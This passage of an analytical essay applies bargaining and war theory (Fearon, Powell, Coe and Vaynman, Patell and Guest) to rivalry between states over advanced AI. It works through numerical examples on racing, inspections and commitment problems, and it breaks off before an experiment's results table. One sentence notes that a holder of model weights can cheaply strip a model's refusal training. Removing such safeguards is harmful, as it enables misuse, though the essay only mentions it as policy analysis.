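Governments could also agree about the present but disagree about the future. Some analysts think self-improving AI could quickly turn a small lead into a decisive one, while others think spies would soon erase any lead. In the Perry World House collection, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated states from stealing their work. He therefore expects other countries to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power.

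Suppose A leads B by a few months in developing advanced AI. Both agree that A will win a race with probability 0.9 if AI starts to speed up its own development, and with probability only 0.3 if it doesn't, because B will mostly catch up. A thinks a speed-up is 75 per cent likely, and B thinks it is 25 per cent likely. A therefore puts its own chance of winning at 0.75, and B puts its own at 0.55. If each would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by racing, A will accept no less than 0.65 of the prize and B no less than 0.45. These shares add up to 1.1, so no deal would satisfy both.

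The rivals in this example have no secrets from each other. They disagree about how AI works, so their estimates would still differ even if inspectors showed each side everything in the other's laboratories. Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not cover this case.

Disagreement can also help. If instead A doubted a speed-up and B expected one, A would put its chance of winning at 0.45 and B would put its own at 0.25, and together they would demand only half the prize. Disagreement about AI is harmful when each side believes the theory that favours it, which is also the theory its own officials and companies have an interest in promoting.

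Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive vary enough for both sides to expect to win. In the same collection, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, better and more cheaply. Sarah Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. A government that is currently ahead has reason to prefer Brundage's forecast, while one that needs time to catch up has reason to prefer Kreps's.

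### Is the waiting the dangerous part?

Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got, what they intend or what would provoke them. A state that can't distinguish a rival's defensive steps from offensive ones assumes the worst and responds in kind, and it may come to think that striking early is safer than falling behind. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union's deep uncertainty about each other led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that reaching AGI quickly and openly could be safer than approaching it slowly in secret.

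She also thinks that AGI itself could reduce misjudgment. Governments could use it to simulate a blockade or a round of sanctions. If the two sides' forecasts agreed even in part, diplomats would have common ground. The forecasts would also bring $p_A + p_B$ closer to 1.

This argument depends more on openness than on speed. Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can observe one another's test results and the scale of their training runs. She accepts that a state may end up at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress while its rival hides its own. Rivals' estimates would move closer together if both were open, even if progress was slow. Faster progress between secretive rivals would leave less time for misjudgments to build up, but also less time to correct them.

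Competition for speed may also reduce the openness that Kreps relies on. Brundage reports that outside testing of new models now lasts a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better safety processes explain part of the change.

The Cold War is a loose parallel, because the crises of 1945 to 1962 came after the atomic bomb existed, not while the superpowers were waiting for it. Uncertainty about who could use a technology to win may therefore continue after it arrives. If rival governments each built their own forecasting system, each system might repeat its government's assumptions. Kreps acknowledges that AGI could amplify existing misperceptions if governments treat its output as neutral truth.

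### Turning the disagreement into a bet

Rivals who disagree about the odds may still agree on a deal whose terms depend on what happens. In the example, they could give A 0.9 of the prize if AI speeds up its own development and 0.3 if it doesn't. A thinks the speed-up is 75 per cent likely, so it expects 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. B thinks it is 25 per cent likely, so it expects 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.55. Each side's expected share equals its own estimate of its chance of winning, and neither loses the 0.1 that it would lose in a race. The optimism that ruled out every fixed division doesn't prevent this deal, because each side thinks the outcome that favours it is more likely.

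They could also bet more. If A got everything after a speed-up and B got everything without one, each would expect 0.75.

Critch and Russell prove that this kind of betting is part of any efficient arrangement between parties with different beliefs. They call a shared AI system's policy efficient if no other policy would be better for one party, by that party's own beliefs, without being worse for the other. An efficient system cannot keep the weights on the parties' goals fixed. At each point it must weight A's goals by

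$$w_A \times P_A(\text{what the system has observed}),$$

where $w_A$ is A's starting weight and $P_A$ is the probability that A gave to those observations in advance, and it must treat B in the same way. The party that predicted events better therefore gains influence.

If A and B start with equal weights and AI does speed up, their weights become 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, a ratio of three to one. If both are risk-neutral, the system gives A everything. If both are risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of their share, they still bet, but only part of their shares, so A gets 90 per cent and B gets 10 per cent. Without a speed-up, the shares are reversed.

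In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour itself, and as before, each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from an even split. If they disagreed less, with Alice only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob only 60 per cent sure of green, each would expect 18 from the bet and both would prefer to split the cake.

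When they see the cake, one of them loses the bet. If it is red, Bob gets nothing, and he no longer holds the belief that made the bet attractive. If he still had an even chance of seizing the cake, a fight would be worth 15 to him before costs, so he would do better to break the agreement. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

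A bolder bet can look better to both sides beforehand but give the loser more reason to break the deal. If the rivals over AI agreed that the winner of the bet would take everything, and no speed-up came, A would be owed nothing. It could still race with a 0.3 chance of winning, which is worth 0.2 after costs, so it would break the deal. Under the smaller bet, which follows what a race would bring in each case, A would be owed 0.3, more than it could get by racing. Even the smaller bet depends on trust if the speed-up comes, because a lead that keeps growing might let A take B's 0.1 at no cost. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* treats such commitment problems as a greater source of danger than private information.

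The rivals would also have to choose an event that both could observe and neither could fake. "The arrival of AGI" would be a poor choice, since people define it so differently. A bet on how fast AI progresses would reward the racing it was meant to prevent, because A could win it by making AI progress faster. Events that neither rival controls would be safer to bet on, but they may have little to do with who would win the contest.

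Critch and Russell also assume that each party knows what the other believes. Rivals over AI would have to learn this from each other, and each could get better terms by overstating its confidence.

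## Why don't the rivals show each other how strong they are?

Rivals who would fight only because they misjudge each other would both do better to share what they know first. Fearon therefore argues that missing information cannot explain a war by itself. An explanation must also show why the leaders didn't share it. In 1914, for example, German leaders could have asked the British and Russian governments what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Fearon argues that although leaders want to avoid war, they also want good terms, which gives them a reason to mislead each other.

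### An offer that a strong rival refuses

Slantchev and Tarar's model, with new numbers, shows how a secret about strength can lead to a fight. Suppose B is either weak, with a 0.3 chance of winning a fight, or strong, with a 0.6 chance. B knows which it is, but A thinks the two are equally likely. Fighting costs each side 0.1, so a weak B accepts any share of at least 0.2 and a strong B any share of at least 0.5. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

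| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong | What A gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B accepts, A keeps 0.5 | B accepts, A keeps 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | B accepts, A keeps 0.8 | B fights, A expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.55 |

If A is risk-neutral, it makes the low offer, which brings a 50 per cent chance of war. Yet whether B is weak or strong, there are deals that both sides would prefer to a fight. These deals give a weak B between 0.2 and 0.4, and a strong B between 0.5 and 0.7. Because the two ranges do not overlap, A has to guess which one applies. If it thought B was more than 60 per cent likely to be strong, it would do better to offer 0.5.

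### Why B can't just say so

If A knew that B was strong, it would offer 0.5 and nobody would fight. But a weak B would also claim to be strong, because its share would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 if A believed it. A therefore learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves this more generally for statements that don't directly affect either side's payoff. Unless A picks its demands partly at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and talking doesn't change the risk of war.

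The crisis of July 1914 followed this pattern. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders knew Russia would say this whether or not it meant to fight. The German foreign secretary, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly he backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

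Leaders can make their words more convincing by backing them with actions that involve sacrifice or risk. Fearon lists five common ways: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public commitments that would lose a leader support at home if they proved false. Expense alone is not enough, because an action shows strength only if a weaker state would not want to copy it. Actions that create a real risk of war meet this test easily, since a strong or determined state fears war less. So a state may rationally run a risk of war to show that it would fight.

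Baliga and Sjöström work out how much of this risk is unavoidable when rivals can sign a binding treaty and bargain in any way they like. In the example, all of it is avoidable. A mediator could propose an even split and let each side accept it or fight. B would accept whether it was weak or strong, and A would accept because fighting a B of unknown strength is worth only 0.45 to it. War happens in the example because A gets to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can gain 0.05 by gambling on it.

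The even split stops working if the damage from fighting is 0.05 for each side instead of 0.1. A strong B then needs 0.55, which leaves A with 0.45, and A would rather fight for an average of 0.5. Under Baliga and Sjöström's formula, the chance of war is now at least 25 per cent, whatever the bargaining procedure. A mediator could reach this minimum by letting B either take 0.4 for certain or ask for 0.55 and accept an even chance of a fight. A weak B gains nothing by pretending to be strong, because the risky option is also worth 0.4 to it on average. A strong B takes the risk. If the larger share carried no risk of a fight, a weak B would ask for it too.

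Rivals find it harder to settle when they hide their strength than when they hide how much a fight would hurt them. If both sides know the odds of winning but not how much a fight would hurt the other, they can divide the prize in proportion to the odds. Each then does better than it would by fighting, however little a fight would hurt it. Rivals over AI could therefore settle without knowing how much the other side fears a race, provided they agreed on each side's chance of winning it.

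### Proof that gives the advantage away

Rivals can estimate some of each other's strength in AI. Data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity, and satellites can photograph them. An outsider who knows how many chips a project has can roughly estimate its computing power. But outsiders cannot see which algorithms the project runs, or how capable a model is if nobody outside the project has used it. Two projects with the same chips may therefore have very different capabilities that only insiders know about.

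A project that wants to prove its strength may have to give some of it up. If it explains a better training method, its rival can use the method too. If it demonstrates that its AI can break into the rival's computers, the rival can fix the weakness. It could show only the results, such as a test score, but the rival might not trust a test it did not run.

Suppose a strong B can prove its strength to A, and the two then share the gains from avoiding a fight equally. If the proof doesn't lower B's chance of winning, B gets 0.6, compared with the 0.5 it would expect from a fight. But if A learns enough from the proof to lower that chance from 0.6 to 0.45, B gets only 0.45, so it would do better to keep its secret and fight. In this example, B gains from proving its strength only if doing so lowers its chance of winning by less than 0.1.

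Japan faced a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought that Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Fearon traces much of the disagreement to what only the Japanese knew. They had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they understood how much their own untested army had improved. But the Russians would have had little reason to believe them if they had simply praised their army, and could have prepared for the attack if the Japanese had explained their plan.

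Some governments prefer to keep their rivals unsure of their strength. Baliga and Sjöström point out that enemies can exploit an unarmed country, while a well-armed one may look like a threat. A country that refuses inspections may deter its enemies without alarming states that only want to be safe. A government that had fallen behind in AI could use secrecy in this way, and one that was ahead might keep quiet so that its rivals don't try harder to catch up.

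### Inspections that reveal too much

B could also let A's inspectors see for themselves. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections must show enough for A to be confident of catching B if it cheats, but not so much that A would gain by attacking B or starting an arms race of its own. These two requirements, they say, often conflict.

A simplified example shows how the requirements can clash. Two equally strong rivals in a dispute over a prize worth 1 agree to limit their weapons, and each would get 0.4 from a fight. Suppose what A's inspectors learn about B's defences raises A's chance of winning by $g$. A could then get $0.4 + g$ by attacking, while B could get 0.4 by shutting the inspectors out and fighting. A deal can satisfy both only if these amounts add up to no more than 1, so $g$ cannot be larger than 0.2, the total cost of fighting. If inspectors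 can't catch cheating without raising A's chance of winning by more than that, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing useful in a fight, a deal would always be possible, however much B was tempted to cheat. With perfect inspections, A would learn at once that B had broken the deal, and would be no worse off militarily than if there had never been one. The obstacle is therefore that A cannot convincingly promise not to use what its inspectors see. Being unable to see whether B is arming does not rule out a deal by itself.

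Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown where its forces were weak, while France refused to accept limits without inspections because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did agree to limits on their largest warships, which spies could check. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help.

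This evidence depends on officials' views of inspections, and officials who disliked a deal for other reasons had a motive to blame spying. Some earlier scholars thought domestic politics was the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that hardliners at home can block a deal because any inspection strict enough to satisfy them would reveal too much.

Inspections have to be more intrusive if what they look for is small, quick to make or similar to something civilian. They are also more dangerous if other secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors could check the first ban at a few large plants. Checking the second might mean searching many military bases for a small activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing. AI software seems closer to the second case.

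*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how the prospects for arms control change when a technology has both civilian and military uses. In the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI look almost the same and both are spread through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's other weapons. But to check a limit on AI models, they would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would fail.

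They propose that the leading states and companies form a "cartel" with rules to make military AI recognizable, for example by marking it digitally or running it on separate hardware. Their example is long-range rockets. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack and kept the launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

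Such rules might help rivals keep track of each other's AI weapons, but would reveal little about who was closer to superintelligence, because a company's general-purpose model would not need a military mark, however capable it was. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the plan works only if nobody can keep a secret lead for long or gain a large advantage by cheating. They expect breakthroughs to stay fairly visible because private companies lead the work and have commercial reasons to publicize it. This argument is less convincing for models that companies use only in their own laboratories. A state that feared a secret and decisive lead would have the most reason to want inspections, but this plan would not reassure it.

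### Would a race be safer if everyone knew the score?

Even if rivals never make a deal, they may race differently if they know how close they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study this with an extension of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team can gain speed by giving up safety. They add luck, so the state with the better performance doesn't always win. A state's performance $k$ is its capability minus its level of safety, and state 1 beats state 2 with probability

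$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}.$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive the race is. A state whose performance is ahead by 0.1, which is what it would gain by giving up a tenth of all possible precautions, wins about 52 per cent of the time if $m$ is 1, 65 per cent if $m$ is 6 and 88 per cent if $m$ is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or both their own and their rivals'. They find that a race is always at least as safe when states know nobody's capability as when each knows only its own. A state that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, but one that knows nobody's capability can't tell whether doing so would help it.

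Learning the rival's capability as well can make the race safer or more dangerous. If the states discover a wide gap, they compete less. If they discover that they are nearly level, both cut safety sharply. The effect is easiest to see in the extreme case in which the state with the better performance always wins. The probability of disaster is then

$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{\eta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in capability and $\eta$ is the enmity between the states, or zero if the gap is larger than the enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.09 means a 90 per cent chance of disaster and a gap of 0.45 means a 50 per cent chance.

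When luck matters more, a small gain in performance is worth less, so states that know they are equally capable have less reason to give up safety. In a simulation with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the race is safer if the states know each other's capability when $m$ is below about 6, but safer if each knows only its own when $m$ is higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases, one for each combination of a wide or narrow gap and public or secret capabilities. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States, which was close behind, sped up a programme it had not treated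 as urgent. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons but are publicly known to be far behind have chosen not to try.

There is only one case of each kind, so these examples illustrate the model but do not test it. Sputnik is also an odd choice, since a failed satellite launch endangers few people. The missile case supports openness most clearly, because better information would have shown the United States that it had no gap to close.

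Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities helps early in a technology's development but can make the final stage more dangerous. For AI, this would mean that openness becomes riskier as the rivals get close to superintelligence.

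However, the states in this model cannot make a deal. In the extreme case, with a gap of 0.09, the leader expects 0.1 from the race and the other state expects 0.01, although the prize is worth 1. Almost any division of a safely built AI would be better for both. States that discover they are nearly level would therefore be in great danger if they raced, but they would also have a lot to gain by negotiating. Openness late in a race is a bad idea mainly if the rivals cannot use what they learn to reach an agreement.

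### Learning from the fight itself

Like Wittman's account of how wars end, Slantchev's notes treat fighting as a source of information. Suppose that in the screening example a weak B also refuses the offer of 0.2, hoping to look strong, so A learns nothing from the refusal. They fight a first battle, which B wins with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. If B wins, the chance that it is strong rises from a half to

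$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.3} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

This is above 60 per cent, the point at which A does better to offer 0.5. If the rest of the war would still cost each side 0.1 and the battle has not changed the odds, A now offers 0.5 and B accepts. If A wins the battle instead, the chance that B is strong falls to about 36 per cent, and A repeats its low offer, which a weak B now has more reason to accept. A can learn more from a battle than from a refusal because a weak B can refuse an offer as easily as a strong one but wins battles less often.

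Rivals learn less from a race if they can hide their progress. Each model a company releases is evidence of how good its methods are. But a company can keep its best model to itself, whereas both armies see who won a battle.

Even without secrecy, a race may end before the rivals have learned enough. Suppose they would need to watch each other's progress for a year to agree on the odds, and that in any month one of them might make a breakthrough that ends the race. If the chance of a breakthrough is 1 per cent a month, the race has an 11 per cent chance of ending within the year. If it is 10 per cent a month, the chance is 72 per cent. If the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would no longer need a deal.

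## Why might a promise to share the gains not be believed?

Rivals who know everything about each other can still end up fighting. If one is about to become much stronger, it may be unable to convince the other that it will share the gains once it has the advantage. Powell thinks this commitment problem explains some wars better than secrecy does.

Powell argues that before the Second World War, a deal with Hitler became harder for Britain as it learned more about him. If wars happened only because of missing information, learning more should have made a deal easier. In the 1930s the British made larger and larger concessions because they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they became surer that nothing they were willing to give would satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he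 did not see "any way of accommodating him".

Powell admits that this reading depends on a judgment about what would have happened if both governments had known everything. On the eve of the attack on Poland, Hitler still expected Britain to stay out. But by the summer of 1940 he knew Britain would stand firm, and he attacked it for that reason.

The informational account also explains long civil wars poorly. Powell cites Fearon's figures for the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon observes that after a few years the two sides usually understand each other's strength and determination well, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why they keep fighting.

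### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide today and another worth 1 to divide tomorrow. A is stronger today, but B will be stronger tomorrow, perhaps because B is building data centres that A cannot match. If they fight today, the winner takes both prizes. A wins with probability 0.7 and the fight costs each side 0.2, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to A and 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to B. If they wait until tomorrow and then fight over the second prize, A wins with probability 0.1 and the fight costs each side 0.1, so fighting is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to A and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to B.

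Both sides know all these numbers. To avoid a fight today, B can offer A all of today's prize. But tomorrow B can offer A nothing, and A will do no better by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 to A, which is less than the 1.2 that fighting today is worth, so A fights today.

The fight wastes 0.4. If B could bind itself to give A 0.3 tomorrow, A would get 1.3 in total and B would get 0.7, so both would be better off than in a fight. But B would gain 0.3 tomorrow by breaking such a promise, and A knows this today, so A has no reason to believe it.

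The result depends partly on who sets tomorrow's terms. If A could make the final offer, A would leave B with the 0.8 B expects from fighting and keep 0.2. Waiting would then be worth 1.2 to A, the same as fighting. If the two split tomorrow's surplus equally, A would get only 0.1 and would still fight today.

A larger shift in power leads to a fight whoever sets the terms, and Powell's general condition shows how large it must be. Let $V$ be the total value of the prizes, $F_A$ and $F_B$ what each side expects from fighting today, and $F_B'$ what B could expect from fighting tomorrow. B will never accept less than $F_B'$ tomorrow, so A can get at most $V - F_B'$ by waiting. A fights if $F_A$ is larger than this, which is the same as

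$$F_B' - F_B > V - F_A - F_B.$$

The left side is how much B's position improves if A waits, and the right side is the surplus. In the example both are 0.4, which is why A is indifferent when it sets the terms. If A's chance of winning tomorrow were 0.05 instead of 0.1, B could expect 0.85 from a fight, and its position would improve by 0.45. A would then fight even if it could set tomorrow's terms. (Powell's own version also lets the rivals value future benefits less than present ones.)

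B has even less to offer if most of the prize lies in the future, as it does with advanced AI. Suppose today's prize is worth 0.1 and tomorrow's is worth 1.9. Fighting today is still worth 1.2 to A. By waiting, A would get 0.1 today and, if B sets the terms, only 0.1 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 0.09 tomorrow, for a total of 0.19. Powerful AI may be worth a great deal, but a developer that doesn't have it yet can't use it to compensate a rival in advance.

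### Three ways to lose a strong position

Fearon described three kinds of commitment problem: preventive attacks, first-strike advantages, and concessions that make the other side stronger. Powell shows that all three work in the same way, because in each a rival that keeps the peace today will bargain from a weaker position tomorrow.

Suppose the rivals care about the future almost as much as the present, and a fight destroys a fraction $d$ of everything they are competing for. Powell's condition then says that they will fight if the odds are about to shift by more than

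$$\frac{d}{1-d}.$$

If a fight destroys 10 per cent, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 30 per cent, the shift has to be larger than 43 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough.

#### Preventive attack

A rival that expects to become weaker may attack before that happens. In disputes between states, this shift in power usually happens because one economy is growing faster than the other. AI could shift power much faster. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a small lead in AI might compound into a much larger one, and that AI systems already help developers build the next generation of systems.

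Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a fight, but A expects its chance to fall to 20 per cent once B's systems start to speed up B's research. A does better to fight now if a fight would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the prize. The fight need not be violent. A might also refuse to join a pause, because B would be stronger than A when the pause ended.

#### First-strike advantage

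A rival may also attack because it fears that the other will attack first. Suppose two equal rivals each have a 75 per cent chance of winning if they attack first and 25 per cent if the other does. A fight destroys 30 per cent of the prize, so attacking first is worth 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525 of the prize to each. Any division leaves at least one of them with half or less, and that side would do better to attack. If attacking first gave a 70 per cent chance, it would be worth 0.49, and the rivals could still settle on a nearly even split.

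In Powell's account, a rival that talks instead of attacking gives the other side the chance to strike first, which shifts the odds in that side's favor, in this case by 50 points.

AI could create this kind of advantage if it let one side disable the other's data centres before the other could respond. A pause in AI development might be unstable for the same reason, even without an attack. If a project could gain a large lead by secretly resuming training, each side would be tempted to resume before the other, although both would prefer a pause that held.

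#### Concessions that shift power

Some prizes are also sources of military strength, such as Powell's examples of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. A state that gives up such territory is weaker the next time its rival makes a demand. Fearon found that the two states still never fight, even over the first concession, if each concession is small and changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The stronger state makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the other no worse off than it would be in a war.

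The danger comes from concessions that make the odds of winning a war jump, such as giving up a mountain pass. If the side that wants more territory also sets the terms, and both sides are patient, a jump of any size can lead to war. If the side that has to concede sets the terms, only a jump larger than $d/(1-d)$ can. That side keeps everything saved by avoiding war, so it can accept a larger loss of power before fighting becomes worthwhile.

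Computing power resembles such territory, since the same chips earn income today and train the next generation of models. Suppose A owns most of the chips and B demands a larger share. If B's chance of winning a fight rises smoothly with its share, A could avoid ever fighting by handing over a few per cent at a time, although it might lose most of its advantage this way.

But a project might need some minimum amount of computing power to train a system that can automate AI research. Suppose one more shipment of chips would take B past that minimum and raise its chance of winning from 20 to 60 per cent. If a fight would destroy 10 per cent of the prize, A would rather fight than send the chips, even if it could set the terms of a later deal. If a fight would destroy 30 per cent, A would do better to send them, because the 40-point rise in B's chance is just under the limit of 43 points. Nobody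 knows whether such a threshold exists or where it lies, so A may not be able to tell a harmless concession from a decisive one.

A could concede access to a model by letting B use it on A's own servers, where A can monitor B's use and cut off access if B breaks the deal. B would keep whatever it had already learned or built, but it would not have the model itself. A could instead hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, but it could not take them back.

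Patell and Guest point out that someone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. So if B promised to use the model only for medicine, A could not build that limit into the copy it handed over. B could also use the copy to develop a stronger successor. Sharing weights or chips therefore seems more likely than sharing anything else to cause a sudden shift in power. Income from AI is safer to share, at least until B can spend it on chips of its own.

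### Trust at home and the cost of keeping the peace

A government may also reject a good deal because it fears its opponents at home. Powell models a country with one faction in power and another out of power. If country A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight that destroys 20 per cent of the prize, both countries would prefer any deal that gives A between 48 and 68 per cent of the prize to a fight. But A's ruling faction keeps four fifths of the country's share if it stays in power and only one fifth if it loses power. The faction has an even chance of staying in power after a deal and a 90 per cent chance after a victory.

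A deal is then worth half of the country's share to the ruling faction, while a fight is worth about 0.355. The faction will therefore refuse any deal that gives the country less than about 0.71, which is more than B will concede. Both factions would gain if the opposition could credibly promise to compensate the rulers for accepting a deal, but nobody could enforce that promise once the opposition took power. An AI race could create an extreme form of this problem if a government expected that winning would let it use the technology to stay in office.

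Powell also describes a commitment problem that doesn't require a shift in power. Rivals who don't trust each other's promises not to attack have to pay for forces to deter an attack. If the rivals are patient and together spend more on deterrence than a fight would cost, at least one of them does better by fighting. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". Rivals over AI could face a similar choice if each had to keep up an expensive project to stay safe from the other.

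### Why a decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case

A decisive strategic advantage is the largest shift in power the theory allows, and under Patell and Guest's definition, its holder can also keep that position indefinitely. In the two-period example, B would certainly win tomorrow's fight at no cost, so it could take all of tomorrow's prize. A could then get at most 1 by waiting, whoever set the terms, so it would fight today, which is worth 1.2 to it. B's position would improve by 0.6, which is more than the surplus of 0.4.

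Governments and companies keep many promises that no court enforces, because they expect to need each other again. Suppose a country would gain 0.3 immediately by breaking a promise but lose 0.1 in every later round of dealings. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, the country can expect nine more rounds, so cheating would lose it 0.9, more than the 0.3 it gained. The prospect of these losses deters cheating only while other countries have something to withhold. A country with a decisive advantage could take what it wanted without their cooperation, so it would no longer face those losses.

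Reputation and sanctions would weaken for the same reason. Patell and Guest, who write about the United States, doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Other states could impose few costs on a country that no longer depended on them, and rapid growth could make a fine that seems enormous today look trivial. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem. The penalty for breaking the promise must be large compared with what the country could gain after it becomes powerful. They think some cost would remain, since a government might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but that this is probably too little to make a promise believable by itself.

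Their *type shift* problem is that a country's intentions can change. A new government may have different aims, and leaders who were restrained while they were weak may want more once nobody can stop them. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival has little evidence about how one would use it and may assume the worst. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B's present government would not abuse a decisive advantage, but sees a 30 per cent chance that, before B gains one, new leaders or a change of mind will make B willing to abuse it. A can then be only 63 per cent sure of its safety. Even if B proved its present good intentions beyond doubt, A would still face a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

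B can't solve the power shift problem by spending money now to show its good faith, because a government with bad intentions would copy the gesture. Patell and Guest argue that a government planning to dominate its rivals has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one does, so it would be at least as willing to pay. (What could make such promises more believable is a separate question.)

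A government's promise may also fail to reassure a rival if private companies are building the AI. Patell and Guest mention AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose abilities Chinese military researchers treated as a sign of the American state's power. If a rival thinks this way, a promise from Washington has to cover what American companies do as well, and the rival may not accept a company's independence as an excuse.

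### Doubt makes reassurance easier

The argument so far assumes that A is certain B will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest point out that a real rival might not be sure that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Each doubt reduces how much reassurance A needs.

Suppose A would lose 1 if B dominated it and 0.3 by fighting a preventive war. A does better to attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 per cent. If A is certain that B will gain a decisive advantage, B has to convince A that the chance of B abusing that advantage is below 30 per cent. But suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 70 per cent chance that B will get it. The chance that B gains the advantage is then 42 per cent, and B only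 has to convince A that the chance of abuse is below about 71 per cent. If A put the chance that B gains the advantage at 25 per cent, it would not attack even if it were certain that B would abuse it.

A might also expect any advantage to be temporary. If it thought it could catch up within a few years, it would only need to trust B to keep its promise until then.

This makes a commitment problem less severe than the two-period example suggests, but the doubt may not last. Patell and Guest expect governments to take the threat more seriously if AI keeps advancing, even if nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is technically possible. Whether A attacks depends on what it believes, so a mistaken fear is as dangerous as a justified one. Openness could also backfire. If B revealed that its AI had begun to improve itself quickly, the two sides might agree more closely on the odds, but A would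 lose the doubt that had kept it from attacking.

### Do people behave this way in experiments?

Historical evidence on shifting power is hard to interpret, because nobody can observe how much leaders cared about the future or what they expected. To control both, *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) used a laboratory experiment with 72 students. In each pair, one player proposed how to divide a resource worth \$1. The other could accept the offer or reject it, which cost each player 20 cents and led to a lottery over who would own the resource from then on. Both players knew that the proposer had a 30 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70 per cent chance in every later round.

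After each round, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. Half of the students played with a 70 per cent chance of another round, which gives about 3.3 rounds on average, and half with a 30 per cent chance. With a 70 per cent chance, the responder could expect about \$2.13 by choosing the lottery in the first round, but only \$1.56 by accepting the whole dollar and then taking the small offers that a stronger proposer would make. In theory, the responder should reject any first offer. With a 30 per cent chance, later rounds mattered less, and the responder should in theory accept 73 cents or more.

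Each student played everyone else in a session of 12 people, and then they repeated the whole exercise. These are the shares of first-round offers that responders rejected:

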